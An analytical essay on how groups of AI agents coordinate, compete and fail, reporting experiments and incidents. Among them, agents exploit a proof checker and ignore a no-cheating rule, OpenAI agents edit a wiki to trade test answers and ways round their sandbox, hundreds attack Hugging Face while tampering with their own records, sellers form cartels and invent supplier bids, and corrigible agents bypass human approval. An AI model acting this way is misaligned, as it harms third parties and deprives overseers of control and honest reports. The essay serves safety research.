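Agents that run on the same model tend to make similar choices. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared software project, and 18 of them gave their part of the work the same name. In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, more than half made one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

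Being alike can help agents coordinate without talking, as it may have done in the pricing game, but it can also make them all fail. In one experiment, the agents had to get their jobs through a computer system with limited capacity, and each decided to request a place many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This happened because the agents all chose the same bad strategy, not because any of them was attacking another.

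Anthropic also had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the game Salib and Goldstein use in their argument for AI rights, and let them talk to one another. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They were copies, and theorists have sometimes hoped that copies would cooperate in this game because each can expect the others to choose as it does. The result counts against the idea that being alike is enough for cooperation. The homogeneity argument depends on that idea if it is to apply to AIs working for different owners.

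Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they would have different instructions and histories. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. In a takeoff, that could mean long periods of calm followed by a sudden change in many agents at once.

### Sharing facts and sharing work

A coalition has to pool what its members know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two strengths of the first candidate, and each knows one strength of the second that the others don't. Each agent sees two strengths against one and prefers the first candidate, but together they know four strengths of the second and should prefer that one.

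Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, 400 times for each model. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, were right about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models were right 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. Human groups make the same mistake. They talk about what everybody knows, and whoever holds the decisive fact doesn't mention it or doesn't press it.

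These agents had no reason to hide anything. AIs with different aims would, like the states in Fearon's account of war that misrepresent their strength. They would also have to notice when an ally was lying. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. If the trend continues, deception will be less of an obstacle to agreement among very capable AIs, unless they get better at lying just as fast.

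Agents have also struggled to share work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, but most were never added, often because they clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well at both sharing files and getting changes accepted. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

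The agents did better when the work divided easily. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security holes in 15 free software projects. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266, while agents working separately found 21, though the group used about four times as much computing. About half of the 266 were in parts of the software that the separate agents weren't told to search. Excluding those, the two methods found roughly the same number for the same amount of computing. But the agents in the group specialised and built their own tools, and the two methods found only 12 of the same holes.

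James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University who has worked extensively with AI agents, told Science News that in many settings they "do not actually work very well as a team". His observation is a reason not to read too much into the more dramatic incidents. A coalition of AIs trying to exclude humans would have to run factories, defend data centres and settle disputes for years, which is more like the fantasy game than the search for security holes.

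### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic based its test of conflict on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, and they became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

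- force, when one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, when all but one gave up;
- truce, when all three agreed to a settlement;
- no settlement within the four hours.

With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable agents aren't reliably better at avoiding conflict and can take forceful action sooner. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that ability alone is unlikely to produce cooperation, because developers train AIs as though the rest of the world won't react. They imagine three booking systems that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure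 tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal even though there are empty tables.

The Mythos 5 results only partly fit this argument. The agents fought over a misunderstanding, as Trivedi and colleagues would expect. But the newer models were much better at working out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. Once they understood that, many apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in.

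Some agents settled their dispute without human help. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program, and the losers handed over the project. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. Its rivals accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

This is a small example of what the coalition view predicts. The agents had opposed aims and fighting was damaging, so they agreed on a procedure and all respected it, without consulting the people they worked for. Dividing up the world is a very different problem, though. An AI that gives up half its data centres may be helpless next year, whereas an agent that loses an argument over programming languages gives up nothing it could use later. Copies of one model may also be more likely than AIs from rival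 companies to find the same procedure fair.

### A cheat that spread through a hundred agents

To see how a large group of agents would collaborate, Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model to prove 71 mathematical statements, Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI 472*. The statements ranged from easy exercises to open problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and study every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions said that cheating was forbidden and would earn no credit.

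In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 of the problems. One of them then found a flaw in the proof checker and used it to get false proofs accepted. These went into the library automatically, where other agents found them and copied the trick. Over the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The agents responded in four ways:

| Response | Share of the 100 agents |
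|---|---|
| Exploiters, which ignored the rule and cheated | 9 per cent |
| Converts, which hesitated and then cheated | 5 per cent |
| Whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and objected | 24 per cent |
| Unaware agents, which never noticed the cheat | 62 per cent |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 opposed it, even though all were copies of a single model. Copies that start out almost alike can thus end up on opposite sides of a dispute within an hour. DeepMind had given the agents different mathematical personas, and they came across the cheat at different times and in different ways, which may be enough to explain the split.

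The objectors still failed to stop the cheating, though they warned their peers, filed complaints, proposed repairs and in one case stopped work in protest. They couldn't remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody at DeepMind was reading the complaints during the run. The view that rivalry protects humans relies on some AIs reporting or restraining others. Many agents here were willing to do this, but they also needed someone to read their reports and the power to act on what they knew.

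The rules also favoured the cheats. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem went permanently to whoever submitted a proof first, so an honest agent could spend most of an hour on a proof and lose the problem to one that cheated in seconds. Some honest agents began cheating for this reason, and others because they had seen cheats go unpunished and decided the warning was a bluff. This is selection pressure on a small scale, although it changed the agents' behaviour rather than replacing the agents. The cheating appeared again in independent runs, so it didn't depend on one chance discovery.

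### The wiki and Hugging Face incidents

In spring 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. They were taking a test that involved looking up information on the web, and were supposed to be able to read pages but not edit them. They found a way to edit the wiki and used it to exchange test answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so there may have been more or fewer than 3,700 of them.

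Willison, a software developer who pieced together a timeline, dates the first posts to 24 May. A volunteer moderator removed some of them on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names that came last in the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, probably because OpenAI had stepped in, and resumed once, briefly, in July.

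The incident became public only in September. OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called it a case of misalignment like others it had disclosed, and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the incident had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. Independent researchers soon found traces of what appeared to be OpenAI's agents on several more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

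The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a practice target by one particular route. The test's designers estimate that the route doesn't work for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages.

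METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. At least 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board when the attack began took part.

The agents' aims were narrow. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one reason per agent. Ninety-seven wanted to learn about the program that would score their test, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

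The effort also rested on a false belief. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task. They didn't use it, because they thought a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. There was no such grader, but hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool it, and some tampered with their own records. As in the groups that chose the wrong job candidate, a shared belief went uncorrected.

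### How the agents organised themselves

The agents on the message board had a rough form of management. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also set up mailboxes, decided who was responsible for which shared files, and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

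These arrangements worked unevenly. One agent took over from a colleague that had gone silent, after looking up how others had handled this, announcing a countdown and receiving no objections. The colleague later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and treated the silence as consent. A third found its work overwritten and suspected a reckless or malicious peer. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

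The agents were notably generous. METR found very little explicit trade and noticed no free-riding, in which an agent lets others do the shared work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests but give the others useful information. Bargaining models, in which each party agrees only to what benefits itself, don't predict this behavior.

However, the generous agents had little to lose. Many were sure that their own task was impossible, and those organising the experiments looked for volunteers with little time left. One volunteer reasoned that its own prospects were probably already close to zero. Anderson reports that OpenAI also attributes the behaviour to training in which agents learn to carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. If so, some of the apparent solidarity may have been a habit of accepting assignments.

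Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset for access, which it regarded as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

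By contrast, 24 of DeepMind's 100 agents objected. One reason may be that they had an obvious place to complain, whereas some of the few OpenAI agents that considered alerting a human saw no easy way to do it. Incentives probably mattered too. Cheating in DeepMind's test took a problem away from an honest agent, which gave honest agents a reason to object. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's success didn't hurt the others and might help them. The models and their training also differed, so the comparison can't show which reason mattered most.

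METR's account has limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the range of dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Nolan quotes critics who say that investigators can't be fully independent of a company that controls their access. The scale of the incident seems well established, but the motives are less certain.

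OpenAI slowed its most advanced development while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). More than 100 companies signed an open letter about attacks by AI. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, possibly the last.

### What carries over to a takeoff

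The evidence doesn't favour coalition or conflict in general. It makes more sense when sorted by whether one agent's gain was another's loss:

| Setting | Was one agent's gain another's loss? | What the agents did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-setting | Partly. Undercutting paid briefly, but high prices paid everyone | Colluded, with or without a private channel | Coalition |
| Wiki and message board | Hardly at all | Shared answers and tools, and on the board attacked together | Coalition among agents with a common aim |
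| Three languages, one program | Yes. Only one could finish its task | Sabotaged one another, then often made peace | Conflict with older models, settlement with newer ones |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Partly. All did best by cooperating | All betrayed one another together | Conflict, even among copies |
| Mathematics problems | Yes. Each problem had one winner | Some cheated and more objected | Depends on the rules and on who enforces them |
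| Pooling private facts | No | Mostly failed, except for Mythos 5 | Depends on the model |

In a takeoff, AIs would have both common and opposed interests. They might all gain from escaping human control and then have to divide the gains. The Hugging Face incident resembles the escape, and the three-language test resembles the division. No experiment or incident covered here combined the two.

Almost all the agents also ran on the same model as the others in their group or on one from the same company. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company. The Anthropic and DeepMind groups each ran on one company's models. Anderson mentions that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so such coordination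 isn't unique to OpenAI's models. But none of these cases shows AIs from rival companies acting together, which a coalition like the one in *AI 2027* would require.

The nine-in-ten participation rate on the message board can't be assumed to hold for AI agents in general. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were only 6 per cent of them, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The incident does show that agents with a common reason to break the rules will readily join forces.

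People disagree about whether the agents' narrow goals are reassuring. Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals as AIs improve. An agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone, so the agents that get stuck and look for help will increasingly be those that have ambitious goals. Ambitious goals may also spread further within a group, because an agent that has one needs to recruit others. When a company shuts such groups down, the most persistent and secretive are the most likely to survive. He accepts that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence, since the group stayed focused on its test to the end. His first argument seems the strongest, because it requires only that agents look for help when they can't manage alone. The claim that ambition spreads within a group is more speculative.

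The agents also had no resources of their own. They ran on OpenAI's computers and stolen access, with fixed budgets. Many of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, ended around 12 July, and the attack declined quickly. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. An AI that owned data centres would be harder to stop, which would make a coalition more durable and more dangerous. It would also have something to lose, so an agent sacrificing itself because its budget is nearly gone is weak evidence that an AI with a million robots would do the same for an ally.

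Owning resources would also make it more harmful for AIs to fight before talking. In the three-language test, a run still counted as a truce if an agent locked out its rivals and later let them back in. An AI that had destroyed a rival's data centres couldn't undo the damage, and might not want to.

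## Whether safe individual agents make a safe group

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. According to Anderson, the safety reports that companies publish with new models contain almost no group tests apart from Vending-Bench Arena. Testing models individually is enough if safety composes, meaning that a group is safe whenever all its members are. Christiano's case for aligning individual systems first is also much stronger if safety composes.

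Some properties of individual agents also hold for the group. If none of a hundred agents can reach the internet, the group can't either. But a group can also do things that no member could do, or would agree to do, alone. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers known as GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for a spying campaign. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into tasks and then had other copies of Claude carry them out. This got past Anthropic's monitoring because each task looked harmless by itself.

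### Two agents that would each wait

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AIs both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each AI can act at once, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is the first AI's payoff:

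| | Second AI acts | Second AI waits | Second AI switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First AI waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First AI switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other AI is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting only 4, so each AI would wait if it were alone. If both wait, they get 6 each, the best result in the table. But an AI that expects the other to act gets 3 from acting and 2 from waiting, so it acts too. If it thinks the other will act with probability q and otherwise wait, waiting is worth 6 − 4q and acting is worth 4 − q, so it should wait only if q is below two-thirds. Two AIs that would each defer to their own government if alone could therefore both ignore their governments because they distrust each other.

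Rivalry between nations isn't necessary for this. The formal result covers two agents that share one human overseer and receive the same payoff as that person. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about a single agent that doesn't know how good its planned action is. Acting gives a payoff of u, switching off gives 0, and waiting lets the human decide. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues use, the human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

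1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time. An agent whose beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is willing to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent defers to the human if it is unsure enough about its action, and stops deferring as it becomes more confident in the action or less confident in the human. With σ and β both equal to 1, it defers if it expects a payoff between −0.5 and 0.5.

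Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects a payoff of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. If the other agent is switched off, each prefers waiting for the marketing manager (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. With both agents on, an agent that waits also risks the manager running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it launches. Leaving aside random strategies, the only stable outcome, where neither agent wants to change its choice, is that both bypass the manager.

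The problem goes away if each campaign has its own budget and the total profit is the sum of their separate profits. The other campaign's profit is then the same whatever an agent does, so it cancels out of the agent's decision. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. This can fail when the total payoff differs from the sum of the separate payoffs. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will wait when alone but not when the other agent launches, because its campaign is then worth 0.55 to it, above the limit of 0.5.

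The proof that corrigibility can fail to compose is solid, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. The advertising example starts very close to the limit, and its agents choose at the same moment, without talking or learning from each other. If they could talk, they might realise that at least one of them was wrong about the campaigns. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs, and they regard it as the norm. The failure also requires a human who makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting would be at least as good as launching, whatever the other agent did.

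*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that even a lone agent whose deference to humans depends on uncertainty can stop deferring if the game repeats, the human is irrational or feedback is burdensome. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranking deference strictly above the task instead, and claims guarantees that extend to agents that create further agents. Such an agent wouldn't skip approval merely to get ahead of a rival. But it might lose to rivals that would, so companies in a race have a reason to choose a different design.

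### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents that ran on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and were based on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had allegedly achieved through discriminatory lending. In the organisation, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same request, a list of the roles and instructions to imagine their discussion.

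The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would get the most views, from a set in which false stories tended to get more. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. For the software, Shen and colleagues counted costs, views, false stories and missed cases. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows how far the organisations' averages differed from the single agents':

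| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals blind gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

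Dividing up the work seems to have caused much of the difference. An agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't consider ethics, while a single agent working on the whole problem always did. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Like the agents that objected to cheating in DeepMind's mathematics test, these objectors had no power to stop the others. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

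The results for Opus 4.5 are more encouraging. The ethics gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, which suggests that better alignment of individual models can carry over to groups. In the third, the news task, single agents and organisations both improved, but the gap between them stayed the same. The organisations also lost most of their business advantage where the ethics gap nearly closed, so their better behaviour may partly be weaker pursuit of profit.

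It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond Claude. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent ones with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send its emails in the right format. The human raters were ordinary online workers rather than experts in ethics or law. The study is good evidence that companies should test groups separately from individual agents, but it doesn't show that groups generally behave worse than their members.

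### Failures that arrive together

A company that runs a thousand copies of a model also has to consider how many will fail at once. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaving on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy misbehaves each day, and the chance of ten or more doing so on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all thousand copies misbehave together about once every three years on average, and none misbehave on other days. Each copy fails at the same average rate in both cases, so the company can't distinguish them by testing copies individually.

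Anderson describes two ways failures can become correlated. Agents can pass a bad idea to one another, or something in a shared environment can affect them all. For example, most agents at an AI company might work in the same code repository, where one corrupted file could mislead every agent that read it. Neither route requires an AI with a secret long-term plan. This matters because developers sometimes cite a model's lack of consistent goals of its own across tasks as evidence that it is safe.

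The July attack on Hugging Face gives different amounts of support to the idea that copies fail together and to Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will become more ambitious:

| Claim | What happened | What Anderson predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies fail together | Some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it | Large groups could turn dangerous suddenly |
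| Ambitious agents form groups | Agents with a modest goal looked for help after getting stuck | As AIs improve, those that get stuck will mostly be the ambitious ones |
| Goals grow within a group | The group kept trying to pass its test | Agents with larger goals will recruit harder, so their goals will spread |
| Shutdowns leave the most persistent groups | OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again | The groups that survive will be more secretive and more ambitious |

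Anderson's prediction about which agents form groups follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 990 of 1,000 agents have modest goals and 10 have ambitious ones. If 40 per cent of the modest agents and all the ambitious ones get stuck, 406 agents look for help, and only 2.5 per cent of them are ambitious. If better models leave only 0.5 per cent of the modest agents and 80 per cent of the ambitious ones stuck, about 13 agents look for help, and 8 of those are ambitious. The groups then have more dangerous aims but are much smaller, and 13 agents may never find one another. The prediction is therefore more worrying if companies run millions of agents.

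The incident supports the claim about correlated failure much better than the claims about ambition. It may still overstate the danger of correlated failure, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking requests. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that developers can currently limit the spread of bad behaviour between agents easily. He suspects that researchers have trouble inventing the kinds of ideas that would spread among real agents.

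### How training shapes groups

How agents behave in a group depends partly on their training. Training them to cooperate can make them defer to their peers. This may have happened on the message board, where OpenAI's agents had been trained to work for a coordinator. Anderson adds that if training limits how much agents can write to one another, they may develop compressed messages that people find hard to read. If each agent is rewarded for its own share of a joint result, it may hide its work from the other agents or claim credit for theirs.

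Training for competition can teach agents to exploit others. Anthropic addressed this problem in the Vending-Bench Arena case by not training Claude Opus 4.8 in business skills or in resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it found none of the earlier deception or grabs for power. But Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

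The change had drawbacks, as Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models and may have become easier to fool. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for the model, reports that on one measure, hidden instructions planted in what an agent reads worked 0.26 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.07 per cent for Opus 4.7. The commentary suggests that dropping the training against hostile agents was responsible. Without that training, an agent is less likely to learn to swindle others, but it also gets less practice at recognising swindles.

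The improvement also didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then set a profit record while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Either Anthropic brought some of the training back or other training can have the same effect. Success doesn't require dishonesty, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices and refunding its customers, although it also took part in cartels.

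This sequence of models is the best evidence that training affects how agents treat one another, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed many other things between versions. Punishing bad behaviour may not be enough to fix the problem, because if cheating still leads to high rewards, training against a monitor could teach agents to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

### Remedies and their costs

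Trivedi and colleagues want developers to train and test agents among other agents that adapt to them. In the usual mathematical model of training, the chance of each new situation s′ depends only on the present situation s and the agent's action a:

P(s′ | s, a)

Once a company releases the agent, people and other AIs learn how it behaves and change their own behaviour. The chances then depend on the agent's whole strategy, π:

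P_π(s′ | s, a)

Trivedi and colleagues think that the more aggressively an agent exploits past patterns, the faster others will make those patterns obsolete. For example, an agent might learn from old records that inventing a rival offer wins a discount. If it does this constantly, suppliers will start to check its claims, and the trick will stop working.

Training of this kind would be expensive, because an agent that practises with nine others that are also learning needs roughly ten times as much computing for each round. It could also backfire, since sellers that learn together may find that forming a cartel earns them the most, as they did in Anthropic's simulated market. The training would have to include the customers, or good stand-ins for them, and take their losses into account.

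Sanctions could help even if the agents' aims stayed the same. In the two-nation case, a penalty of more than 1 for acting without approval would make waiting the best choice whatever the other AI did. If inspectors caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Sanctions work only on agents that have something to lose. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were close to the end of their runs, so a fine would have done little to deter them. Sanctions also need an enforcer that can punish the strongest AI, and whoever controls that enforcer gains a great deal of power.

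A bad reputation is a milder penalty that loses an agent future business, but it works only if the agent keeps the same identity. The agents on the German wiki chose their own names, and an agent that can take a new name after each fraud has no reputation to protect. Permanent identities would solve this, but they would make it easier to spy on the agents' users and harder for newcomers to find partners. Reputation can also strengthen a cartel, because members can see who has undercut the agreed price.

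Agents also need a way to settle disputes without sabotage. The contest between Anthropic's agents over programming languages provided one, but it did not account for the losing agents' users. A human arbitrator could protect those users but would leave the agents idle for hours or days. Companies could avoid some disputes entirely by giving agents separate files and budgets, though they would lose some of the benefits of joint work. This separation would also bring the agents' payoffs closer to the additive case, in which corrigible agents form a corrigible group.

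Using different models makes it less likely that they all fail at once. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. If the monitors are copies that make the same errors, 10 per cent do. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models than the agents they watch, which he says is still unusual. But this may require a company to give a competitor access to its work, or to use a weaker model that is worse at interpreting the agents' activity.

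Using a variety of models is a disadvantage if a single bad one can do serious damage. If each model independently has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is about 86 per cent for a company that uses three, compared with 95 per cent for a company that uses one. Companies therefore have more to gain from varied monitors than from varied agents with access to dangerous tools.

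### Whether AIs could build the institutions themselves

Some of Critch's critics expected aligned AIs to work out how to cooperate. If they are right, people should focus on aligning individual systems, since capable AIs could design better courts, contracts and inspections than people could. The vetoes on OpenAI's message board and the truces between Anthropic's newer models suggest that current agents already have some talent for this.

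But agents that aren't aligned can use the same skills too. Agents used those vetoes to help organise an attack, and the sellers in Anthropic's market used their skill at reaching agreement to fix prices. AIs can build institutions quickly, but those institutions will protect people only if some of the builders care about people or have to answer to them. Even well-aligned AIs might disappoint people who had no AI working for them, since each AI would be bargaining for its own user.

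Timing is also a problem. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an AI system can change in days, whereas laws and customs take months or years, and that a group can get stuck in a bad arrangement. AIs capable and trustworthy enough to fix this might arrive only after less trustworthy ones have set the rules. The reply therefore seems right about the later part of a takeoff, provided that alignment succeeds, but weaker about the beginning, when companies are already running thousands of imperfect agents together.

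People could start with simple institutions, such as identity records and penalties for unapproved actions, and let AIs improve them later. But institutions work only while those they govern accept them. If AIs rewrote the rules faster than people could read them, people would have good reason to stop accepting them, even if every change was an improvement.
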